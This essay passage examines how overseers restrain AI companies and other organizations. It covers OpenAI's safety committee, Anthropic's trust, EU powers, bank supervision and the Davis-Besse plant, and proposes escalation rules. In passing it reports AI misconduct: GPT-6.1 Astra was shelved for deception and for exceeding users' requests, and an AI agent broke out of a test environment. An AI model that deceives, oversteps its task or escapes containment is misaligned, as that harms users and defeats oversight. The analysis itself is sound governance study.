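The agreements also limit what the committee may weigh. On safety and security, its members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. In the earlier worked example, a stop caused losses of 100 across everyone affected. If 70 of that was lost profit, a committee that followed the rule strictly would count only the other 30. If a stop were its only option, it should then stop any release with an expected harm above 30. In practice the rule may change decisions less than this, because members could argue that a careful company serves the mission by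 earning money and staying ahead of careless rivals, and that argument would be hard to disprove.

### A short public record

For some time the committee wouldn't discuss its record. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which combines a delay with a required fix. But he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

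Six months later, Kolter had to answer in Elon Musk's lawsuit. He described the two formal requests for delay and the many other delays caused by the committee's requests for data. An approval right should work this way. Managers couldn't finish the review without supplying the data, so the committee didn't have to order most of these delays.

The record roughly matches Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with many questions at the base, two formal requests above them, and no publicly known halt at the top. The committee made both requests within about 20 months of gaining its authority in September 2024, and OpenAI released many models in that period. However, a timid committee could produce the same record by asking many questions, because questions are easy, and making formal requests only when it expected managers to agree. Kolter's testimony that nobody pushed back fits this explanation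 too. A better test would be a case in which the committee asked for something that managers badly wanted to refuse.

There are decent reasons to keep the proceedings confidential. Managers will probably speak more freely in private, and a public account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Confidentiality also needn't weaken the committee's influence over managers, since they know what it has asked for.

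But secrecy could make it harder for the committee to halt a release that staff and investors want. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most employees had heard no detailed reasons and sided with him. Ayres and Braithwaite expected patient escalation to earn an overseer a reputation for fairness, but employees can't give a committee credit for warnings they never heard about. If the committee had already publicly reported two or three delays, with the reason for each and what changed as a result, a halt would look less like a sudden attack on the company.

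It could publish these details some months after each release, when attackers would gain little from them. The California agreement requires OpenAI to report at least once a year on progress toward its mission, and that report would be an obvious place for the details. The agreement doesn't require the report to mention the committee, but Not For Private Gain has asked for the first report to disclose when and how the committee required mitigations or held up a model.

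The campaign also wants to know what the committee knew, before the summer's break-in, about OpenAI's earlier security failures. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, which is a sensible job for it, but an overseer that hears about a problem only afterwards has missed the time when a question or a short pause would have helped most. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive whatever safety information the directors receive, but this helps only if managers tell the directors about problems.

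### Staff, votes and money

Not For Private Gain suggests that the committee's part-time members may have no staff of their own. If so, a member can still see that a question is open and ask for three more weeks, but judging whether engineers have stopped a model from deceiving people, or only taught it to pass the test, takes far more work. A committee without staff will therefore probably rely on delays and requests for information, and leave the choice of a fix to managers. Kolter described much the same thing in court, though his few answers there are too little to support a firm conclusion.

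Under the California agreement, the company must supply, free of charge, the people and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, it is probably because nobody has insisted on getting them. The company may also have lent the committee staff without announcing it.

An engineer on loan to the committee from the company would know the models well, but might hesitate to object to a release because he or she would later go back to work for the managers behind it. Someone from outside would be freer to object, but would take longer to understand what was going on. The committee would probably do best with a few of each.

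Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who could insist on staff would mostly be making that demand of themselves. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That description leaves out the nonprofit's power to halt the company's releases, though he was answering a question about safety research and may not have meant to deny the committee's role.

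The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who, like Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. By early September 2026 it had instead added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Then Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. OpenAI has kept this promise if he stays off the company's board.

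In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of AI causing a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. The committee now has a member who knows the subject well and is openly worried about it.

A new member's vote alone may not change much. Suppose four members would accept release plans with risk scores of up to 60, 70, 80 and 90, and a plan needs three votes to pass. The riskiest plan that can pass scores 70. If a fifth member joins who would accept nothing above 35, and three votes are still enough, a plan that scores 70 still passes. The new member makes a difference only by persuading somebody or by finding out something the others didn't know. An expert has a good chance of doing both,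 which is another reason for the committee to have staff.

Members who serve only on the nonprofit's board, as Kolter does, have one more advantage, because they have no seat on the company's board to lose if they annoy investors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), stockholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. Such a removal is fairly unlikely in any case, because the nonprofit held 26% of the shares in 2025. If votes follow shares, the other stockholders would need about 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds without the nonprofit.

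In addition to that stake, the nonprofit receives extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this could bias the committee toward speed. The members don't personally receive the money, and they aren't allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide about safety. But the nonprofit gives money to good causes, so its directors could easily come to see a higher share price as progress on the mission. I expect this to matter little for a three-week delay, which would hardly affect a 15-year target, and more for a long halt.

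### Who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI used several of the smaller tools on itself in August and September 2026. On August 18 it announced new safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the summer's incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and restarted it ten days later. Days before the announcement, Anthropic had said it saw no need to slow down, because it considered its own safeguards strong enough (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

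OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company then delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it tested protections against misuse. When it released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, it limited access to the hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had planned to release at the Critical level. The sequence of a pause, a delay and a restricted release is close to what the imaginary committee might have chosen for its password problem.

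A much firmer decision followed on September 28, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized task and how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

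The public accounts attribute this decision to OpenAI as a whole, and it isn't clear who inside the company made it. Managers probably did, because Jain works for them and the framework leaves such decisions to them. But the committee may have asked for a repair that the engineers couldn't finish by October. Or managers may have dropped the model because they expected the committee to refuse it. That would be an example of Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, since the committee would have restrained the managers without acting.

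These possibilities have different implications for the argument about overseers. If managers acted only on their own judgment, the episode shows that a company can restrain itself when test results are bad enough, but it is not evidence about the committee. If the committee required a repair, it used a strong measure against a valuable product and kept its position. Someone with access to the minutes could compare the date managers submitted the model for review with the date they gave up on it. If they never submitted it, even the minutes might not be enough to tell which happened.

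The decision also shows that stopping a release is less drastic than dismissing a chief executive. OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same base model while it works on the faults, so for the project as a whole, the stop works like a long required fix. Stopping a release also costs less when releases are frequent. If a model would earn $10 million a week until its successor arrives, cancelling its release loses up to $520 million over that period when the successor is a year away, and up to $100 million when it is ten weeks away. The premise that overseers' main powers are enormously costly to use is therefore weaker when they are stopping a single version of a product that the company replaces every few months.

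It still hurts the company. OpenAI made its announcement the day before its annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for a "seemingly unilateral" decision, meaning one that no government had forced on it. But he thinks it is "negligent and naive" to rely on a private company for such decisions, because the company earns more from having the best model and its rivals may be less careful.

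Barring OpenAI's committee from considering stockholders' interests partly addresses the worry about profit, but not the worry about rivals, because the committee has no say over anyone else's models. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

### Anthropic's trust

Under its published terms, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has few powers between asking questions or giving advice and replacing most of the directors. If the imaginary password problem arose at Anthropic, the trustees could ask for the test results and recommend a delay. If managers refused, the trustees' next formal step would be to replace directors, unless the blocking power reported in the press covers releases.

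Advice may have been enough at least once. The trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its Mythos model, and the company did. This would be an example of an overseer getting a conditional approval without the power to impose one. But Anthropic's managers had their own reasons to be careful with a model unusually good at hacking, and they might have limited the release without the advice.

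The trustees can also use their power to choose directors gradually, filling one seat at a time rather than replacing the majority in a crisis. They can choose people who would favour a rule that no major model is released until the board's safety committee has approved it. The board could adopt this rule by an ordinary vote, and the trust would then have helped to create a power of delay that it doesn't hold itself. This would take months, so it would have to happen before a dispute. The trustees also couldn't be sure of the result, because directors owe their duties to the company and don't have to do what the trustees ask.

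As of early October 2026, the trustees had not filled the trust's empty board seat, although doing so would have been among the mildest steps they could take. They may have been looking for the right person, but the vacancy is still a small piece of evidence against the premise that overseers will use a measure if it has few downsides for them.

It is unclear how easily a supermajority of stockholders could remove the trust. If the co-founders' 50.1% of the votes counts toward that supermajority, other investors can't remove the trust without votes from some of the founders. That would protect the trustees from impatient investors, but it would also let the people who run the company help decide whether their overseer survives, which might make the trustees reluctant to oppose them.

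### The European Commission's ladder

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a fairly complete set of graduated tools for general-purpose models, mainly in Articles 91 to 93. The Commission can start by asking a company for documents and information. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must give them access. It can then require the company to meet its obligations under the Act.

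If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a risk on a European scale, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. As a last step, it can require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before requiring any of this, the Commission can hold a formal dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce a risk in a particular way, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This is useful for an overseer that knows less about the model than the company does, because the company proposes the solution.

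The Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer questions as well as for failing to carry out a measure, so fines are not a separate step. At the maximum of 3%, a company with a turnover of €20 billion would pay €600 million.

Before these powers took effect, the Commission could do little except keep asking companies for access to their models. In May 2026, it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a headline cited in AI Law Wiki's *News May 11 2026* (2026), OpenAI would give the EU access to its new cyber model, while Anthropic was "still holding out on Mythos". Since August 2, a company that refuses access for an evaluation has risked a fine, and the Commission began sending formal requests for information within weeks of that date.

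The ladder has two weaknesses as a way to restrain releases. First, the Commission usually acts after people have begun to use a model, because AI companies don't need its permission to put a general-purpose model on the European market. OpenAI's committee can delay a release, but the Commission has to take away something that customers already depend on. Second, the FDA's experience with accelerated approval suggests that taking it away gets harder every month.

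The Commission also needs quite strong evidence for some of the milder steps. Suspicion is enough for it to ask questions or run an evaluation, but not to require a fix. That is understandable in a law that binds companies across a continent, but it means a board or committee inside the company should be able to act sooner.

### Attorneys general, state laws and Washington

The California and Delaware attorneys general can monitor OpenAI's overseers. California's agreement entitles the state's attorney general to meet members of the nonprofit's board twice a year and the company's senior people every quarter. The nonprofit must give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's written consent.

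Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could, in principle, intervene if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to require adequate mitigations or to halt a dangerous release. This is a version of the three-sided pyramid that Gunningham and his colleagues proposed, in which one overseer can turn to another for help. A committee that wanted a delay could remind managers that the state might later ask why the committee hadn't insisted on one. But an attorney general would find it difficult to prove the committee had been too lenient, since its members could always say they had weighed the risk and disagreed. Nothing about the content of the regular meetings is public.

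California also has a law, SB 53, that covers frontier AI developers in general. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. The law mainly lets the state enforce a company's own promises. It doesn't give officials the power to block a model.

The threat of a fine for breaking its promises also gives a company a reason to promise less, and to keep its more ambitious commitments in a document that the law doesn't reach. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under the Californian law and as its public summary under the EU's voluntary code of practice. The older Preparedness Framework commits the company to work with outside evaluators and covers models that it uses only internally. Not For Private Gain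 criticizes the newer document because it says that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, and because most of it applies to models that other people can use. OpenAI says that it will keep using both documents, though this doesn't remove the incentive to promise less in the one that the law covers.

A state could reduce this problem by setting a minimum for what a framework must contain, or by bringing in people who can judge its quality. Illinois has chosen the second option with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is closer to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident.

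The federal government has relied mostly on agreements. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Microsoft, Google and xAI to test their models for security risks before release. The department then removed the details from its website, while the administration was sensitive about which office should lead such work. Such testing can give an overseer the knowledge it needs to require a fix, but it doesn't give the testers the power to do so.

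Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, Reuters reported on December 3. The auditors could be a real help to a committee without staff. How much they help will depend largely on whether they report to the overseers or only to the managers who hire them.

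If a company ignores what testers or auditors find, the federal government can do little short of a measure like the export-control order of June 2026, which the Commerce Department softened only after issuing it. The federal government therefore fits the first premise better than the Commission does.

### The tools side by side

| Overseer | Tools short of a stop | Strongest power | Known use | What remains undisclosed |
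|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Ask for data; delay a release; require mitigations | Halt a release | Two formal requests for delay; other delays while it waited for data | Which models, for how long and what changed; the terms of its approval right; any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Advise; receive notice; ask for information; fill board seats one at a time | Replace a majority of the directors | Elected directors; reportedly encouraged a limited release of Mythos | The terms of its reported power to block decisions; who has the final word on a dangerous release |
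| European Commission | Ask for information; evaluate; accept binding commitments; require mitigations; fine | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Formal requests for information since August 2026 | What the companies answered |
| California and Delaware attorneys general, over OpenAI | Hold regular meetings; receive notice of changes | Go to court | Negotiated the 2025 agreements | What they discuss at the meetings |
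| States, under their AI laws | Require published frameworks and incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Fine a developer | OpenAI has published a framework under California's law | Whether officials are investigating any breach |
| US federal government | Test models by agreement; outside auditors under the White House accord | Restrict access through export controls | Testing agreements with three companies; the June 2026 order against Anthropic | The details of the testing agreements |

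## When smaller measures put off a stop that was needed

OpenAI's safety committee and the European Commission can both respond to a problem by asking another question or requesting further mitigation. Because these measures are easy to use, an overseer can always choose one more of them over a stop. Each may be sensible in itself, but together they can delay a stop until it is too late. This is the main objection to the premise that measures that are easier to use would restrain powerful organizations.

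Suppose an AI model already in use has a fault that does expected harm of 12 a month. Withdrawing the model would mean a loss of 100. A warning means a loss of 2, and if it works, the company repairs the fault by the end of the month. An overseer that sends one more warning before withdrawing the model loses 14 either way, and another 100 if the warning fails. This is better than withdrawing the model at once if the warning has more than a 14% chance of working.

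Now suppose the overseer is at first 80% sure that the company is willing to make the repair. Each warning has an even chance of working if the company is willing, and no chance if it isn't. The first warning then has a 40% chance of success. Each failure makes it likelier that the company is unwilling, so the chance falls to 33% for the second warning, 25% for the third, 17% for the fourth and 10% for the fifth. The overseer should send four warnings and then withdraw the model.

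An overseer that blames each failure on bad luck will keep sending warnings forever. Even one that learns from the failures can keep delaying if withdrawal becomes more harmful while it waits, as happens when patients come to depend on a drug whose maker is late with its trial. If the harm from withdrawal has risen to 200 by the time the fourth warning fails, a fifth is worth sending if its chance of working is above 7%, and its chance is 10%. Unlike the earlier one-time choice between a fix and a stop, where the fix had to prevent about 72% of the harm, this choice recurs every month, and delay can make further delay look reasonable.

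### Silicon Valley Bank

California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on March 10, 2023. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, mostly by taking large uninsured deposits from technology companies and their investors. It put much of this money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank's managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day.

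The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was SVB's main federal supervisor, and it published an unusually frank review of its own work. According to the review's *Executive Summary*, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. A finding tells a bank to correct a fault, but it is weaker than an enforcement action. Fifteen of the findings had been open for more than a year, the oldest since June 2019. Supervisors had marked 12 of the 31 as needing immediate attention, yet five of those had been open for more than a year.

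The supervisors had several chances to do more. In the autumn of 2021, a new team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient, but decided it lacked support for the downgrade because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. The supervisors issued the downgrade in August 2022, which created a presumption that they would take at least an informal enforcement action. They spent more than seven months drafting one, a memorandum of understanding. Several agencies had to review the text, and officials wondered whether to wait for the results of upcoming examinations. The bank failed before the supervisors delivered the memorandum.

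The Federal Reserve concluded that its approach had been "too deliberative" and had depended too much on consensus and on collecting more evidence. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a memorandum about its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. Scheduled supervision hours also fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank grew. The reviewers found the root cause of the delays "difficult to ascertain".

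SVB's supervisors gave up much of the advantage of having milder measures by wanting strong evidence even for an informal memorandum. The bank seems to have got used to their findings. According to the reviewers, its board often treated them as a compliance exercise.

*JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023), given to a House committee, offers another explanation for the failure, arguing that supervisors already had considerable tools and needed to direct them at the core risks. The list of findings partly supports this. At least 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or security, and only one, from November 2022, concerned the modelling of interest-rate risk. Faster escalation might therefore have improved SVB's computer systems without changing the securities it held. But SVB ran out of liquidity, the ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back, and six findings from November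 2021 concerned liquidity.

Nobody at the Federal Reserve seems to have been close to closing SVB in 2021, and a supervisor with no other power would probably have waited too, so we also can't conclude that small measures replaced a closure. The supervisors mainly failed to use the powers in the middle of the pyramid, such as restricting the bank's growth or requiring it to sell assets. Federal Reserve officials described both powers to the auditors for GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

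### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a better example of a small measure replacing a stop, because its overseer had prepared to order one. In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, asked plants to check for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid. Plants that hadn't done so were to shut down and inspect by December 31. An NRC official later called this a request, not a regulatory requirement, according to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002). By late autumn only Davis-Besse and one other plant hadn't done the inspection.

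NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but the agency never issued it. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. According to the campaign group NIRS, the NRC let the plant run until February 16, about halfway between the shutdown date in the draft order and the one FirstEnergy wanted.

When the company finally inspected the lid, it found cracked nozzles and a cavity about 6¾ inches deep, eaten away by leaking boric acid. GAO (2004) called this the most serious safety issue for the country's commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

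The NRC's inspector general reported that staff had allowed the delay of about six weeks largely because they were concerned about the financial effect on FirstEnergy (ENR, a construction trade magazine). The agency's commissioners strongly disagreed. Writing on their behalf, the chairman, Meserve (2003), called the delay "slight" and said that one of the report's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The inspector general and the commissioners agree that there was a delay but disagree about how much the owner's costs influenced the decision.

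Considering the owner's costs can be reasonable. The overseer in the worked example counts everybody's losses, and a winter shutdown would have hurt people besides FirstEnergy's shareholders. The bigger problem was that the NRC badly underestimated the harm it was comparing with those costs. Its staff were worried about cracks and didn't expect a cavity, which only an inspection could reveal. Delaying the shutdown put off the inspection that would have taught the NRC the most, whereas testers can use a delay in a product's release to learn more about it.

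The six weeks can't explain most of the damage. GAO's report includes a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid that an NRC inspector at the plant could have seen in 2000, so the agency had missed an earlier and easier chance to ask questions. No accident happened before the February shutdown, but the NRC could not have known that none would.

### Prompt corrective action

One proposed solution is an automatic trigger, a rule fixed in advance that imposes a measure when a condition is met and leaves the overseer little or no choice. A rule requiring the NRC to shut any plant that missed the deadline would have ended the bargaining over Davis-Besse's date.

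American banking law has had such triggers since 1991. In the 1980s regulators had often been slow to act against failing banks and savings institutions. GAO's *Bank Supervision*, published in 1991, found that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of the 72 cases it examined. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest measures available. GAO proposed a "tripwire system" that would require forceful action against specific unsafe practices.

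Congress adopted a system called prompt corrective action, but tied it to capital instead of practices. Capital is roughly what would be left for a bank's owners if it sold everything and paid its debts, so it is the cushion that absorbs losses. The law requires regulators to respond more severely as the cushion shrinks:

| Level | When a bank reaches it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalized | Total capital is below 8% of the bank's assets, weighted by risk | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, stops paying dividends and accepts limits on growth |
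| Significantly undercapitalized | Total capital is below 6% | The regulator also imposes at least one stronger measure, such as making the bank sell shares or replace managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, is 2% of total assets or less | The regulator puts the bank under outside control, normally within 90 days |

Other capital ratios can also put a bank in the first two levels. At the third level, a regulator can choose a different response only after documenting why it would work better and getting the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The law therefore reverses the usual position by requiring a regulator that wants to wait to justify the delay.

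The results have been disappointing. More than 300 insured institutions failed between 2007 and 2011, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion, according to GAO. Its auditors concluded that the system hadn't prevented losses to the fund, American Banker reported. The triggers may still have helped, though. Regulators were dealing with a severe financial crisis, and nobody knows how much more the failures would have cost if regulators had been free to wait. The count of failures also leaves out banks that raised capital to stay above 8%.

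But capital is a late signal. A bank makes a bad loan years before it has to admit the loss, and by then there may be little left to save. GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures, Here's Our Roadmap* points out that SVB still had strong capital measures in 2022. The bank never reached the triggers, so they had no effect. The rules also let SVB leave some losses on its securities out of its official capital. Under the pre-2019 rules, that capital would have been $1.9 billion lower in December 2022, though this probably wouldn't have been enough to reach a trigger either.

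A trigger based on liquidity might have worked better. The Federal Reserve estimated that under the pre-2019 rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. But December was only three months before the bank failed.

Overseers can put off adopting triggers, just as they can put off warnings. In 2011, GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on things other than capital. Regulators considered them but didn't add any (ABA Banking Journal (2023)). Congress had separately required the Federal Reserve to write a rule by January 2012 for intervening earlier at large financial companies. The Federal Reserve proposed one in 2012 but hadn't finished it when GAO checked again in November 2024.

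### What rigid rules cost

Federal Reserve officials gave GAO reasonable grounds for their reluctance. Banks keep liquid assets to spend in a crisis. If the regulator must punish any bank whose reserve falls below a set level, a bank may hoard money when it should be paying depositors. With triggers tied to market prices, traders who know that a certain price will force the regulator to act may have a reason to move the price.

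A trigger can also miss dangerous cases and flag harmless ones. Say that companies test 200 AI models for a dangerous ability that 10 of them have, and the test is correct 90% of the time. It catches 9 of the 10, but it also flags 19 of the 190 harmless models. If every flag causes a pause, 19 of the 28 pauses are needless. Managers would soon complain, correctly, that the rule mostly stopped safe products.

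People also learn to pass a test without reducing the danger it is meant to measure. SVB had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022, its managers dealt with a breach by changing the model's assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money there, which lowered the measured risk but not the real risk. A bank has at least as much reason to do the same with a regulator's limits.

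Finally, people subject to a rule will press to change it when it starts to constrain them. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which tougher standards generally apply to banks, and the Federal Reserve then doubled its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. The Fed's change delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. It also discouraged supervisors from acting before a bank reached the new threshold. Some told the reviewers that senior officials didn't want them to "pull forward" the stricter standards to a bank below $100 billion, even though SVB was plainly about to reach that size.

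### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies have made promises that resemble automatic triggers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards needed at each level. If the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

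This could have helped a director or trustee who wanted a pause, because they would have had to argue only that the company had reached a level without the matching safeguards, not that the danger justified the loss. But the trigger was weak, because Anthropic wrote the levels, judged whether it had reached them, and could change the policy.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the general commitment to pause from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0). In a statement, the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*). Any pause now depends on the judgment of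 Anthropic's leaders.

Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and to have outside reviewers examine some of the reports. Anthropic (2026) presented these measures as ways to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy has kept changing, and by July 8 it had reached version 3.4.

The argument about competitors has some force. In the earlier worked example, a rival that would cause half the harm anyway raised the threshold for a stop from 100 to 200. A pause could even do net harm if it handed the lead to a less careful company. However, Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a pause was always likely to set it back most when the race was closest. The argument is a better reason for never making the promise than for dropping it after others had begun to rely on it.

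Some people had relied on Anthropic's earlier commitments. The LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said almost exactly that more than a dozen times. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now see such promises from any AI company as worthless. If they are right, the revision weakened Anthropic's policy and will also make it harder for overseers elsewhere to get managers to take their own written limits seriously.

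An honest policy with weaker promises is better than a strong one that the company wouldn't keep, as a defender of the revision could say. But the trustees and directors still lost a rule they could have pointed to, and now have to make the case for a pause from the beginning each time.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

If competition makes it hard for one company to pause alone, companies could agree to pause at the same point. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to keep people in control while companies keep building more capable AI.

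OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next words or word fragments. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

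OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI leaves out most of what would make it a trigger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a company that exceeded it. The proposal does give a reason for shared rules. After an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment in September, OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time, "at a real competitive cost".

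Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches the model to do things such as write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also game it, and it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

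The gap can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same score on the first stage of training, but overall capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on that stage would have allowed both. Lorica adds that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, so a company might respond to the limit by taking a less safe route to the same capability. This would be worse than SVB's change of assumptions, which hid a risk but didn't add one.

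Kaplan objects to the measure, not to limits as such. Several measures would be harder to game than one, though they would also produce more false alarms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation that include a "speed limit" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A law would address the problem of competitors better than a voluntary agreement, at least among the companies it covered.

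### Three ways to make an overseer escalate

Setting a deadline for each measure, after which the overseer must move to a stronger one, is a middle option between complete freedom and a rigid trigger. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, aims to present a proposed enforcement action within six months of starting the review that led to it. If a six-month deadline had applied to SVB's liquidity findings of November 2021, it would have expired in May 2022, ten months before the bank failed.

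Deadlines suit faults that take a predictable time to repair. Federal Reserve examiners told GAO that a bank may need one or two annual examination cycles just to understand the root cause of a problem. A tight deadline can also encourage a repair that lasts only until the next inspection, as it did in the nursing homes that kept moving in and out of compliance. Supervisors may also avoid setting a deadline. For several years, SVB's supervisors raised its weaknesses in managing interest-rate risk only as informal advice, so a deadline attached to formal findings would not have applied to those weaknesses.

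Another option is to let the overseer decide whether to escalate, but require it to explain publicly when it doesn't. The FDIC adopted an internal version of this rule in August 2023. If a bank hasn't corrected a serious fault by the next examination cycle, examiners must consider a stronger measure and explain to their managers in writing if they decide against it. The agency later said it intended to require escalation in these cases (regreport.info's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks* (2024)).

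Public explanations are risky for banks, because a supervisor's published doubts could start the run it fears. That problem hardly arises with a nuclear plant or an AI company. If the NRC had been required to publish its reasons for accepting February 16, outsiders could have asked about FirstEnergy's finances while there was still time to change the date. But an explanation only creates pressure, so if an overseer published a bland paragraph about continuing discussions and nobody objected, nothing would change.

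The last option is a trigger with a recorded override. A measure takes effect automatically when a condition is met, unless the overseer votes to prevent it and records its reasons. Banking law already does something like this for critically undercapitalized banks. Under such a rule, the Davis-Besse plant would have shut on December 31 unless a named official had signed a decision to let it run. The official might well have signed, but would then have been responsible for the decision, whereas nobody has to take much responsibility for an order that is never issued.

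An override also deals with false alarms, as long as they aren't too common. In the example of the 200 AI models, the overseer would be right to override 19 of the 28 triggers, and people who sign 19 sensible exceptions may not look closely at the twentieth. To reduce this danger, each override could expire after a month or two, so that the overseer has to defend it again. The automatic measure could also be modest, because false alarms matter less if they only cause a two-week delay. The overseer would then still decide whether to impose a full stop, but with the release already on hold.

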